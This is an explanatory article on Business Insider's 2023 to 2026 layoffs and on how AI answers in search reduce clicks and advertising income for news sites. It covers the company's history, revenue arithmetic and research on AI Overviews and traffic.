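# Business Insider's December 2026 job cuts and the effect of AI answers on its web traffic

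## How a news site earns money from visits, and how AI answers reduce them

On 2 December 2026 the news site Business Insider began cutting about 25% of its staff, its third round of layoffs that year (Katz, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*, 2026). Its chief executive, Christian Baesler, told employees in a memo that search and social platforms send less reliable traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly" (Roush, *Business Insider layoffs*, 2026).

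Business Insider, owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, covers markets, technology, careers, media and the economy, and publishes breaking news, personal essays and long video documentaries. The brand turns 20 in 2027 and, by Baesler's count, has 38 million YouTube subscribers and 234 million followers across social networks. But followers on social networks read or watch on someone else's platform, and most of the company's business has depended to some degree on visits to its own pages.

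### Which income depends on visits

Advertising depends most directly on visits, because advertisers pay roughly by the number of times people see an ad. Commissions come next. When an article recommends a mattress and a reader buys one through its link, the shop pays the site a share of the price. Publishers call this commerce, and it depends heavily on search because people who are about to buy something tend to look it up first.

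Subscription income is steadier because subscribers pay every month whether or not they open the site, so it holds up for a while after visits drop. But people usually read a site for free before they pay for it, so a site with fewer new readers will eventually sign up fewer subscribers. Events earn money from tickets and sponsors, and licensing earns it from other companies that pay to republish or use the journalism. Neither depends directly on visits to the site, although sponsors do want a well-known name.

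Advertising doesn't always depend on visits to the website. An ad beside an article needs a visit, but an ad in a newsletter or a sponsored video series does not. People Inc., the publisher of *InStyle*, therefore reports "non-session-based" revenue, meaning revenue that doesn't depend on visits. It includes events, sponsorships, email, licensing and campaigns on social networks. Digiday's *Media Briefing* put it at 41% of the company's digital revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, so more than half still depended on visits.

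The figure for Business Insider is less precise. In May 2025 Barbara Peng, then chief executive, told staff that 70% of the business had "some degree of traffic sensitivity", in a memo that Roush published in *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff* (2025). That phrase could cover both an ad that loses its only viewer and a subscription that somebody might not renew next year. The 70% therefore shows how much of the company was exposed, but not how much income the company would lose from a given fall in visits.

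### One search, with and without an AI answer

Suppose somebody searches Google for how much notice to give before leaving a job, and Google's ranking systems place a Business Insider article third in the results. If the person clicks on it, the visit is a referral because it came through a link on another service, and it counts as search traffic because that link was an unpaid search result. The site can then earn money in three ways, all of which depend on that click. While the page loads, advertisers' software bids for the ad spaces on it, and the site earns a few cents from the winning ads. If the article links to a paid CV-writing service and the reader signs up, the site earns a commission. The page may also invite the reader to subscribe.

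Google also benefited from the arrangement, since it was useful only if there were pages worth finding. In an earlier memo, which Talking Biz News published, Peng described Google's old role as that of a "helpful librarian" who organized publishers' work for readers, and said both sides understood that useful pages would do well.

An AI answer is text that an AI system writes in response to a question. It appears above the links in search results, so the reader may not need to open a website. According to Google's guide for site owners, its ordinary ranking systems first retrieve relevant pages from the search index. A model then uses those pages to write a response and shows links to pages that support it. The model can also run several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best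 herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

Our job-leaver reads that two weeks' notice is customary in the United States and closes the tab. The model may well have used the Business Insider article as one of its sources, and the link may have been on the screen. But the page never loaded, so it showed no ads and led to no purchases. Fan-out can make the site lose more than one visit, because the answer may already cover follow-up questions, such as how to word the letter, for which the reader would once have opened a second and a third page.

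A publisher can therefore be prominent in AI answers and earn little from it. In another memo that Roush published in *Business Insider CEO* (2026), Peng told staff in March 2026 that Business Insider was among the sources that large language models cite most in the world. A citation brings in no advertising money unless someone clicks it. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods for a group of websites. The article found that Google's AI features showed links to every site more often in the later period, but that for most sites a smaller share of those appearances led to a click.

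In its guide to appearing in AI answers, Google advises sites against what it calls commodity content, such as "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", and recommends first-hand accounts, such as one family's story of waiving a house inspection. The same distinction is a fair guide to which pages an AI answer can replace. A list of common tips loses nearly all its value to somebody who has just read the tips in an AI answer. A personal essay loses less, and so does an exclusive story, at least until other sites have repeated its main facts.

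### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

People meet AI answers in three main places, and a publisher's link looks different in each.

An AI Overview is the summary that Google places above the ordinary links on some results pages. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts the audience for AI Overviews at more than two billion people a month. Google told site owners in 2025 that the summaries often do not appear, because it shows them only where its systems judge that they add something to the ordinary results. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to the links in Google's AI answers, including more links right next to the sentences they support, labels on links to publications the reader subscribes to, previews when a desktop user hovers over a link, and suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers. In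 October, Google moved links higher up in the text, according to *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026). Since 2025, Google has also underlined certain terms in AI Overviews that open a new Google search rather than a publisher's page, according to Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews*.

AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which answers a question with AI-generated text and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Like an AI Overview, it places links within and beside the text, but it may use different models and techniques, so the same question can bring up different sources. The important difference for publishers is that AI Mode has no ordinary list of links below the answer, so a site that the answer doesn't link to can't get visits from a lower search result.

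A chatbot such as ChatGPT is separate from the search engine, so a person who asks it a question may never go to Google. It can answer from what its model learned in training, in which case it may give no links, or it can search the web first and include links in its answer.

Publishers can keep their sites out of Google's AI answers with a setting that began to reach site owners worldwide at the end of August 2026, as Schwartz reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (2026). The setting offers limited protection, because if one site withdraws its article on notice periods, Google can still write the answer from other sites' articles, and the site that withdrew loses its link in the answer. Some of its readers may come back through the ordinary results, but Wilson-Beales points out that publishers cannot tell how many from Google's figures.

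### The arithmetic

Three numbers decide what a site earns from search:

income from search = searches × click-through rate × revenue per visit

"Searches" here means searches that show a link to the site. The click-through rate is the share of those searches in which somebody clicks the link. Revenue per visit is the site's income from visits divided by the number of visits.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A site's links appear in 1,000,000 searches a month, people click them in 10% of those searches, and every thousand visits earn $30. The site gets 100,000 visits and earns $3,000 a month. Then Google starts to show an AI answer on half of those searches, and the click-through rate on that half drops from 10% to 5%. That half now brings 25,000 visits instead of 50,000, while the other half still brings 50,000. Monthly visits fall to 75,000 and income to $2,250.

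The site has lost a quarter of its search income, because AI answers appeared on half of its searches and halved the click-through rate on those. The overall loss is the share of searches that show an AI answer multiplied by the proportional fall in clicks on those searches. Even if an AI Overview greatly reduces clicks on a single search, one can infer little about a particular publisher's loss without also knowing how often its subjects bring up an AI Overview.

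The number of searches and the revenue per visit can change too. When someone asks a chatbot instead of searching, the number of searches falls but the click-through rate stays the same, so a publisher who watches only click-through rates will miss the loss. Revenue per visit, however, can rise. In the example, the site recovers its $3,000 if it raises revenue from $30 to $40 per thousand visits. Business Insider had a much larger increase for a time. Peng wrote in May 2025 that each visit earned twice as much as it had two years earlier, which, taken at face value, makes up for losing half of all visits. But revenue per visit is an average, so it also rises if the lost visits are mostly quick ones from search that earned little, even though the site earns no more.

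Google denies that its AI answers deprive websites of visits. It says that they send billions of clicks to the web every week, and that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate there than in Google Search overall, according to a statement quoted in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), an early check of ten sites, found that the click-through rate from Google's AI results was less than half the rate from its web results. Even if Google's figures hold for the web at large, they cover only the clicks that happened. To tell whether AI answers reduce visits, a publisher would also need to know how many clicks the same searches would have brought without an AI answer on the page.

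### From fewer visits to fewer jobs

A news site's costs barely fall when it gets fewer visits. A reporter spends the same time on a story whether 5,000 or 50,000 people read it, and the editor, video producer and site engineer earn the same salaries. The site saves a little on the computers that deliver its pages. If the work behind the invented example costs $2,600 a month, the site made a monthly profit of $400 before the AI answers and loses $350 a month afterwards.

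Managers can respond by trying to earn more from each visit, finding income that doesn't depend on visits, accepting a loss, or cutting the payroll. In May 2025 Peng announced an events business, withdrew from most of the company's commerce business because it relied on search, and cut 21% of the staff. She wanted a company small enough to absorb "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", so the size of the cut reflected a judgement about future traffic as well as the losses to date. A 25% fall in visits doesn't automatically call for a 25% cut in staff, and it is a coincidence that the invented example and the layoffs of December 2026 share that figure.

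AI can lead to journalists losing their jobs by taking a publisher's readers or by doing the employees' work. "Layoffs because of AI" describes both, but they need not occur in the same company. A newsroom that has never used an AI tool can lose readers to AI Overviews, while a publisher whose traffic is growing can replace its copy editors with a model. Evidence of the first is in the visitor numbers, and evidence of the second is in who or what now does the departed staff's tasks. The first can also lead to the second, when a company that has lost income uses software to cover for people it can no longer afford.

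In the May 2025 memo, Peng both warned about traffic and described the company's own use of AI. Peng wrote that more than 70% of employees regularly used a business version of ChatGPT, with a target of 100%, and that the company was exploring how AI could make its shared services more efficient. The same memo announced the job cuts, but Peng did not write that AI would take over the work of the people who were leaving. When Baesler explained in December 2026 why the company had to change, he mentioned AI only as something that answers readers' questions.

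## 2007 to 2025: growth through search and social media, then repeated cuts

Business Insider's founders designed it to draw readers from elsewhere on the web, and by 2026 it had relied on those readers for almost 20 years.

### Fast articles for Google and Facebook

Henry Blodget, the best known of the founders, had been a star internet analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch. After the dot-com crash, regulators accused him of praising companies in public while criticizing them in private emails. In 2003 he settled for $4 million without admitting guilt, and the settlement barred him from the financial industry for life, according to Institutional Investor's 2020 profile *Henry Blodget Was Banned From the Financial Industry*. In 2007 he started Silicon Alley Insider, a blog meant to cover New York's technology companies, with Kevin Ryan and Dwight Merriman, both veterans of the online advertising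 company DoubleClick. Three people ran the blog from a loading dock.

The site dropped that plan almost at once and widened its subject, because half of the traffic came from California and a story about Apple did much better than one about a local start-up. In an interview for Digital Riptide (2013), Blodget said the staff looked at what readers liked, published more of it, and published less of everything else. They added a site about Wall Street, then merged the two under one brand. The company took the name Business Insider in 2009, according to Barbara Peng (Business Insider, 2023). By Blodget's account, the audience grew from 2,000 people on the first day to about a million a month after a year and 25 million a month by March 2013.

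The early articles read almost like Wall Street research. A small group of influential people loved them, but Blodget decided that there were "not enough to make a media business", so the site added personalities and lighter stories. Digiday's *Inside Business Insider's Business*, a profile written when the newsroom had about 50 people, opens with the site's slideshow of the 15 sexiest programmers alive. Kevin Wassong, president of the financial site Minyanville, told Digiday that a business publication would run such a slideshow because a website that depends on advertising needs a large audience.

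So Business Insider earned little from each visit and needed a great many visits and cheap articles to make up for it. Blodget estimated in 2013 that his site was about half the size of the *Wall Street Journal*'s, with 50 people in the newsroom compared with about 1,700 at the *Journal*. He expected automated buying to push down advertising prices across the industry, and thought that his company could survive on rates far below average but that newspapers could not. Carl Fremont, an executive at the advertising agency Digitas, told Digiday that the site had "nothing unique for advertisers".

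Editors wrote headlines for search engines and spread the articles through Google and Facebook. A television in the lobby showed which stories had the most views at that moment. Blodget told Digital Riptide that older media companies tried to capture and keep readers, whereas Google had shown that the money was in finding people "on their way somewhere" and helping them get there. A site can quickly build an enormous audience this way, but many of those readers have no habit of visiting it and stop coming when the service that sent them starts showing them something else.

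The site also relied on aggregation, summarizing other outlets' stories and linking to the originals. CJR's *Business Insider and Over-Aggregation* (2011) passed on a common complaint that a rewrite can be complete enough to leave readers no reason to click through to the original. Publishers, including Business Insider, now make nearly the same complaint about AI answers.

### Axel Springer's purchase and the first subscriptions

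The company made a tiny profit in 2010, then raised more money and deliberately ran at a loss in 2011 and 2012 to grow. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, became an investor. Axel Springer, which owns the German newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, wanted a digital business in the United States and bought about 9% of Business Insider in early 2015. That deal valued the company at $200 million, according to AdExchanger's *Axel Springer Will Spend $343M To Acquire Business Insider* (2015).

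Eight months later Axel Springer agreed to pay $343 million for another 88%, which brought its stake to 97%. Bezos kept the rest until the following year. The price valued the whole company at $442 million, or $390 million excluding its cash. Axel Springer's press release, published in World of Print's *Leading Digital Publisher Axel Springer Acquires Business Insider* (2015), reported 76 million visitors a month and more than 325 staff, about half of them journalists. Axel Springer emphasized the size of that audience, which it said would increase its own by two-thirds. The $442 million valuation works out to a little under $6 per monthly visitor.

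Business Insider already had paid products, but they were small. Its research service, BI Intelligence, had about 5,000 subscribers in April 2016, according to Nieman Lab's *As Business Insider grows its brand outside the U.S* (2016). BI Prime, a subscription for ordinary readers, followed in November 2017. The company described it as "freemium", with some exclusive financial reporting behind a paywall and the vast majority of articles still free, according to Roush's *Business Insider rolls out paid content financial news site* (2017). The company could therefore sell subscriptions without turning away most of the people who came from search and Facebook.

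This went well for several years. Axel Springer reported that Business Insider made a profit in 2018 on revenue of $100 million. By January 2020 the company had about 200,000 paying subscribers, according to Poynter (2020). Advertising had supplied 85% of revenue in 2013, and in 2020 Blodget told Institutional Investor that it supplied only half. Some of that change may have come from a merger rather than from readers paying for news, because the company had just combined its research arm with eMarketer, a market research firm that Axel Springer also owned.

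### From Business Insider to Insider and back

In 2016 the company launched a lifestyle publication called Insider alongside Business Insider. In January 2020 Blodget told staff that within five years he wanted the two together to have a million subscribers, a billion readers a month and 1,000 journalists and analysts, about double the number at the time. The billion would include people who read or watched on other platforms. Blodget put the existing audience, counted the same way, at 375 million, while the measurement firm Comscore counted just under 100 million people a month in the United States.

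On 2 February 2021 the whole publication became Insider. Blodget told Axios that he wanted to reach a broader population with more politics, travel and lifestyle coverage (*Insider Inc. to drop Business Insider name amid massive global expansion*, 2021). Nicholas Carlson, the editor-in-chief, planned to add 100 journalists to a newsroom of 500 and was also interested in religion, relationships and parenting. In a memo that Talking Biz News published, Blodget assured staff that the company would keep expanding its business and technology coverage. Carlson called that coverage the core of the subscription strategy.

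The name lasted less than three years. In November 2023 Blodget stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of the board. Peng, who had been president since 2021, succeeded him and brought back the name Business Insider. She told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article quoted in Climateer Investing's *Media* (2023), that she wanted readers to be "coming to us first". The company would put more emphasis on subscribers and less on traffic from social platforms. Carlson said the old name would remind everyone that this was not "some generic news website built for everybody", though the 2021 plan had aimed for roughly that kind of site.

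### Facebook, Google's rankings and advertising

By the time of that reversal, Facebook was sending far fewer people to news sites. Tobitt (2025), in *Publisher traffic sources*, examined data on 565 news sites in the United States and Britain from Chartbeat, which measures publishers' traffic. Facebook sent those sites 1.5 billion referrals in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and 1.4 billion in August 2021. Referrals then fell to 368.6 million in December 2024, about a quarter of the peak. They rose to 474.6 million by July 2025, after Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would show more political content to people who wanted it.

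Facebook had chosen to favour users' posts over publishers'. It had also closed Instant Articles, a feature that loaded news stories quickly, and publishing executives suspected that it was showing people less of anything that took them off the platform, according to Digiday's *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic*. Referrals from X, formerly Twitter, fell by 75% between January 2019 and July 2025, but X had never sent nearly as many as Facebook. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* reported in October 2023 that visits from both platforms to the biggest news sites had collapsed within a year.

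The Chartbeat figures cover a large group of sites, not Business Insider in particular, but few publishers had embraced Facebook more eagerly. Business Insider also expanded into general news in 2021, when Facebook referrals were still close to their peak, so the timing turned out badly.

News sites came to rely more on Google and less on social networks. Search supplied 15.5% of the Chartbeat group's traffic in January 2019 and 19% in July 2025, counting visits from Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google recommends to people who have not searched for anything. Over the same period, the share from social networks fell from 17.3% to 13%.

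In 2023 Google released its "Helpful Content Update", a large revision of its ranking systems meant to favour reliable and authoritative sources. Keys writes in *Google search changes result in layoffs at Business Insider* that small independent sites suffered first. A later change lowered the rankings of publishers that, like Business Insider, earned commissions from product recommendations, including Forbes, CNN and *Time*. In an early 2024 memo published by Talking Biz News, Peng told staff that traffic from Google had been "especially volatile" for publishers over the previous month.

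A site can lose search visits because its rankings fall or because AI answers replace clicks. When Google moves an article from third place to thirtieth, other sites get the clicks, but when an AI answer satisfies the reader, there may be no click for anyone. A publisher that sees only its own falling traffic can easily mistake one cause for the other, which matters a good deal for understanding the cuts of 2025.

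Axios also attributed a record number of media job cuts in 2023 partly to a slower advertising market and less reliable traffic. When it announced Peng's appointment, Business Insider described a "sharp downturn in the advertising industry" (quoted in Valinsky, *Insider changes back to its former name*). The company earned more from advertising than from any other source, so it was hurt both by fewer visits from Facebook and by advertisers having less to spend.

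### The cuts of April 2023 and January 2024

On 20 April 2023 Peng, then still president, told staff that the company would cut about 10% of "our team". Peng wrote in the memo, which Roush published in *Insider is laying off 10 percent of its US staff* (2023), that "economic headwinds" had hurt clients and partners and were now hurting the company. As the headline indicates, the 10% refers to US employees. International teams kept their jobs, according to International Business Times' *Insider Lays Off 10% Of Staff As BuzzFeed News Shuts Down*, which also reported that BuzzFeed was closing its news operation and cutting 15% of its own staff.

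The newsroom was testing an AI chatbot at the time. When Gizmodo asked whether the layoffs were related, a spokesperson replied, "Of course not." Peng's memo contains nothing that contradicts this. The company employed about 950 people worldwide, so 10% of the American staff was fewer than 95 jobs. A 13-day strike by US journalists reportedly saved 22 of them.

The next round came on 25 January 2024, ten weeks after the company took back its old name. Maher (2024), in *Business Insider planning to cut 8% of staff worldwide*, reported that it covered 8% of employees worldwide and calculated that about 40 of 500 journalists would go if the cuts fell evenly. The earlier 10% cut covered only American staff, so the percentages do not show which round was larger.

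The company's explanation had also changed, and suggested a change of direction more than an emergency. In the memo Roush published in *Business Insider laying off 8% of staff* (2024), Peng wrote that the company now had a plan and a clear audience, was investing in what its core readers valued, and therefore had to "scale back in some areas". A few weeks or months later, in the memo about Google's volatility, Peng described the company as on track financially.

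Some of the people who lost their jobs interpreted it differently. An employee told Maher that a significant proportion of them worked on entertainment and life, although Carlson had told the London office only weeks before that those subjects would be a focus of the new Business Insider. The employee said they had done the "thankless task of getting high traffic numbers". Cutting their jobs is hard to reconcile with Carlson's assurance, but it fits Peng's plan quite well, because a company that has decided to stop pursuing a mass audience has less need for staff who were good at attracting one.

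### When Google launched its AI answers

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, almost four months after the second round of cuts. Elizabeth Reid, who then ran Google Search, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would have them within a week and that Google expected to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. Reid (2024) also told publishers in *Generative AI in Search* that a link in an AI Overview got more clicks than it would have as an ordinary result for the same search.

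Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 and offering it across the United States on 20 May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Begins Adding AI Mode to Search Experience in US*. Google said in its announcement, *AI in Search*, that AI Overviews had increased the use of Google by more than 10% in its biggest markets for the kinds of searches that show them. This does not show whether websites got more visits, since people can search more and click less.

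AI Overviews cannot have caused much of the trouble behind the cuts of April 2023 and January 2024, because only people who had joined Google's experiment could see them. Peng was already worried about ChatGPT, however. In the early 2024 memo, Peng put its audience at 180 million users and warned that when an AI system summarized Business Insider's articles, "we don't make any money to support our journalism". Peng argued that the company had to be paid for such use and cited its deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a precedent. The warning was about the future, and the losses the company had suffered by then had other causes, chiefly Facebook and the advertising market.

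### The 21% cut of May 2025

On 29 May 2025, nine days after AI Mode began its American launch, Peng announced the largest cut so far, about 21% of staff, affecting every department. Those losing their jobs would get an email within 15 minutes. The company also proposed changes in Britain, where a separate process applied. MediaPost could not establish how many people the 21% represented (*'Business Insider' Lays Off 21% Of Staff*).

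Peng gave three reasons in the memo, which Roush published. The first was a change in coverage. When it was called Insider, the site had "cast a wide net", and it would now scale back subjects that had once done well on other platforms but no longer brought in many readers. Its most loyal readers subscribed and came back for particular kinds of coverage, so the company would hire in those areas. The newsroom had already doubled its original reporting under Jamie Heller, who became editor-in-chief at the end of 2024. These changes continued the plan of late 2023.

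Peng's second reason was the company's exposure to traffic. Peng cited the figures of 70% and of doubled revenue per visit here, along with the aim of making the company small enough to absorb extreme drops. Most of the commerce business would close because it relied on search, although a few successful parts would stay. A new events business, BI Live, would earn money from sponsors and in-person audiences. Peng said that BI Live had already seen demand and would keep hiring. The company was cutting many more jobs elsewhere than it was adding there.

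The third reason was AI as a tool for the company's own work, which Peng summed up as going "all-in on AI".

Peng did not put a number on "extreme", but a rough calculation suggests that a staff cut of this size could absorb a fall in visits of perhaps a third, not a half or more. If the traffic-sensitive 70% moved in exact proportion to visits, a 30% fall in visits would remove 21% of the company's income. A 21% staff cut would not fully offset that loss, because wages are not the company's only cost. But "some degree" of sensitivity surely means that part of the 70% would fall by less than visits did, and the company could also keep raising its revenue per visit.

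Reporters disagreed about which fall in traffic Peng meant. *Business Insider cuts 21% of workforce, memo shows*, a Reuters report by Lamba, connected the layoffs with shrinking search traffic and with people getting news summaries from tools such as ChatGPT. Keys instead blamed Google's ranking changes, but acknowledged that Peng had not mentioned Google search or the social platforms. Peng had written only of "a major shift in how people find and consume information", which could mean either. The exit from commerce fits both explanations, because Google had been ranking publishers with commerce sections lower and AI answers can also recommend products.

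The evidence better supports Keys's explanation for the years before May 2024, and after that date the two causes overlap. AI Mode, at least, had been widely available for only nine days and can hardly have contributed to losses the company had already suffered, though it may have influenced what Peng expected next.

### The union's answer

The Insider Union, which represents Business Insider's US journalists, said management intended to lay off about 20% of its members. In a joint statement with its parent union, the NewsGuild of New York, it called the cut "the third round of layoffs in as many years" and said employees were bearing the consequences of "the strategic failures of Business Insider's leadership". In the statement, which appears in TheWrap's *Business Insider Lays Off 21% of Staff*, the union also accused Axel Springer, a company worth billions, of a "brazen pivot away from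 journalism toward greed". It said that praising the newsroom's use of AI in the same email as the layoffs was tone-deaf at the very least.

The union's criticism of the company's strategy was reasonable. In a little over four years, the company had dropped its name to become a general publication, expanded its newsroom to match, taken the name back and laid off people who covered the general subjects. Facebook's retreat hurt every publisher that depended on it, but Business Insider chose to expand into parenting and religion in 2021. The same approach had worked for more than a decade before that, though, and Peng had begun reversing the expansion 18 months before the 2025 cut. A better strategy probably would not have avoided layoffs altogether, since the advertising slump hit other publishers too.

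The accusation of greed is harder to judge. Axel Springer told reporters that its other American titles, including Politico and Morning Brew, would not face cuts, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider Makes Huge Staff Cuts as It Goes 'All-In' on AI*. An owner that simply wanted more profit from journalism might have cut there too. The difference could reflect mistakes at Business Insider, as the union would argue, or equally the way the other two make money. Morning Brew is mainly a newsletter business, and Politico sells expensive subscriptions to professionals, so neither needs a constant supply of visitors from Google.

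### What the 2025 cut was supposed to achieve

Peng planned to make the company less dependent on traffic by building up events and attracting readers who returned out of habit. From early 2024, the main target was the number of people who visited on at least two days a week. But until income from these sources grew, the plan still required a large audience, and a paywall keeps many casual readers out.

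The company struggled with that choice. In early 2024 Peng reported that a new AI-based paywall was bringing in 75% more subscriptions than the old one, which blocked everybody. By November 2025 the company had quietly lifted its paywall. *Business Insider lifts its paywall* (Roush, 2025) relayed the news from Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status. Darcy wrote that traffic had "cratered" once the company put up a stiff paywall, and he cited a 38% fall in visits over the year to September 2025. If Darcy is right, the company caused some of that loss itself. Lifting the paywall also undercut the May plan, because free articles earn money mainly from advertising.

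For a while the results looked good. In a January 2026 memo that Roush published, Peng told staff that traffic had been steady since August, return visits were 12% higher than in the previous six months, and events had exceeded their targets. In March, Roush published another memo, in which Peng reported more visits in January and February than a year earlier, even though AI Overviews had reduced traffic to publishers generally. Peng credited original reporting, which by then made up more than 80% of what the site published. Removing the paywall probably helped too, by opening articles to people who would not have paid for them.

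In May 2025, Peng aimed to make the company small enough that a steep fall in visits, whatever the cause, would not force it to shrink again.

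## What studies of 2025 and 2026 found about AI answers and clicks

When Peng warned of extreme drops in traffic in May 2025, publishers had little independent research on how many visits they would lose to AI answers. By the end of 2026, researchers had recorded what people click on results pages, compared visits to Wikipedia across languages, and hidden AI Overviews from randomly chosen people. The researchers agree that people click less when a summary sits at the top of the page. It is harder to say how many visits a particular news site loses as a result, and estimates vary widely.

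### Clicks on pages with and without an AI Overview

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, a research organization that doesn't depend on search traffic for its income. Its panel of 900 US adults, chosen to represent the population, let software record their browsing throughout March 2025. That month, 58% of them made at least one search that produced an AI summary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes Pew's method. The panel made 68,879 different searches. In April the researchers collected the results page for each one, noted whether it had an AI Overview, and checked which page the person had opened next. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of those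 visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The researchers collected the pages in April, so some will have had a summary that was missing in March, or lacked one that had been there. Such random errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so they probably didn't create the gap.

The bigger difficulty is that Google shows AI Overviews for some kinds of searches and not others. Somebody who types "Business Insider" into Google will almost certainly click through to the site, while somebody who asks how many ounces are in a pound wants a number and might not have clicked anything even before AI Overviews existed. Pew found that Google showed summaries more often for long searches, questions, and searches containing both a noun and a verb. Some of the difference between the 8% and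 15% click rates could therefore come from the kinds of searches people made.

To deal with this, the researchers used a statistical model to compare searches of similar length and grammar and to account for some people clicking more than others. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. But the researchers could not account for what each person wanted, and Chapekis and colleagues say their data cannot support a claim about cause.

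Google accused Pew of using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", meaning an unrepresentative set of searches. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google neither explained the flaws nor released its own numbers.

Marketing companies have published larger estimates, which the trade news site PPC Land collected. The marketing software company Ahrefs compared 300,000 search terms and estimated in April 2025 that top-ranking pages lost 34.5% of their clicks, a figure it raised to 58% in February 2026. The agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates for 42 clients fell by 61% on searches with AI Overviews between June 2024 and September 2025. Both companies sell help to site owners worried about search, and neither could control for which searches Google chose to summarize.

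Google keeps changing which searches show AI Overviews, which makes changes in click-through rates harder to interpret. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports that the click-through rate on searches without an AI Overview rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. People may have become more likely to click on those pages. But the average would also rise if Google had added AI Overviews to searches that rarely led to clicks, because the remaining searches would be the ones that led to clicks more often.

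### What publishers counted

*Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), a report by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, uses Chartbeat data from 2,576 news sites around the world, including 797 in the United States. Google search sent the whole group 33% fewer visits in November 2025 than in November 2024, and sent the American sites 38% fewer. The institute says it is not clear how much of the decline AI Overviews caused.

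Measuring from November 2024 probably makes the fall look worse than it was, because many people look for news in the month of a US presidential election. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports from the same data that search referrals were down only 21% since May 2023. If both figures describe the same sites, referrals must have risen by nearly a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024 before they fell by a third. By November 2024, AI Overviews had been available to everyone in the United States for six months and had not pushed the group's search visits below their 2023 level.

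A smaller survey, by Digital Content Next, a trade association of large American publishers, found a smaller loss. It covered eight weeks in May and June 2025. The association's chief executive, Kint (2025), reported in *Facts* that 19 companies answered and that the median company received 10% fewer referrals from Google search than a year earlier. Digiday reported that the median loss was 7% for the 12 news companies and 14% for the seven others. Results varied from week to week; the news companies were down 16% in the week of 25 May, for example.

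The association lobbies for publishers, and Kint used the survey to call for licensing payments and tighter regulation of Google. Members with losses to report may also have been more likely to respond. But American users already had AI Overviews during most of the 2024 baseline weeks, so the survey measured changes in the second year of AI Overviews and would miss any loss that occurred as soon as they arrived.

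The most extreme figure comes from DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, which told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). DMG Media was trying to persuade the regulator to act, and the figure describes the worst case, so it is weak evidence about a typical page.

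Journalists who can't get a publisher's own numbers often turn to firms such as Similarweb, which estimate traffic from outside. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites Similarweb's estimate that Business Insider lost around 40% of its traffic in a year. Such estimates need some caution because the firms may smooth their figures over time and fill gaps in one source of traffic with information from another. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) simulates the effects of these practices. In one simulation, the reported traffic from a source rises while the true traffic falls, which shows that this error is possible but not how often it happens.

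### Wikipedia in English, German and French

None of these counts can separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effects of elections, changes in Google's rankings or a general loss of interest in news. To do that, researchers need a comparison with similar pages whose readers did not get AI Overviews. Some such pages exist because Google introduced the feature in the United States in May 2024 but in the European Union only in early 2025.

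Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to study Wikipedia, which publishes the number of visits each article gets from search engines. They matched 499,927 English articles with the German articles on the same subjects and followed both from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most of German Wikipedia's readers are in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

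Before May 2024 the average English article in the sample received 4,222 search visits a month, and from May onwards it received 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. AI Overviews can't be responsible for all of the fall, because the German articles also lost visits, falling 10.8%, from 624 a month to 557. If the English articles had declined at the German rate, they would have received about 3,764 visits. They received 5.45% fewer, and the researchers attribute this gap to AI Overviews.

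Given the reported standard errors, the true figure is probably between about 3% and 8%. A second comparison, with 530,873 French articles, gave a fall of 4.82%, with a likely range of about 2% to 7%.

The method assumes that English and German visits would have moved in proportion if Google had never introduced the feature. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this by pretending that AI Overviews had arrived in March 2024, and found no significant effect at the false date. Their result also holds if the assumption is moderately wrong. A third comparison, with Japanese articles over a shorter period, gave a much larger fall of 16.5%. The researchers use it only as evidence of the effect's direction, because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience. Still, the gap between 5% and 16.5% shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of comparison.

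The 5% drop for Wikipedia isn't directly comparable with Pew's larger figures. Pew looked only at searches that showed an AI Overview, while the Wikipedia figure averages over every search visit to the English edition, including visits from countries without AI Overviews, from other search engines, and from searches with no summary. If the whole loss fell on American readers, and they made up 40% of search visits, their visits dropped by about 13%. That estimate is probably near the high end, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024, so readers there may account for some of the loss.

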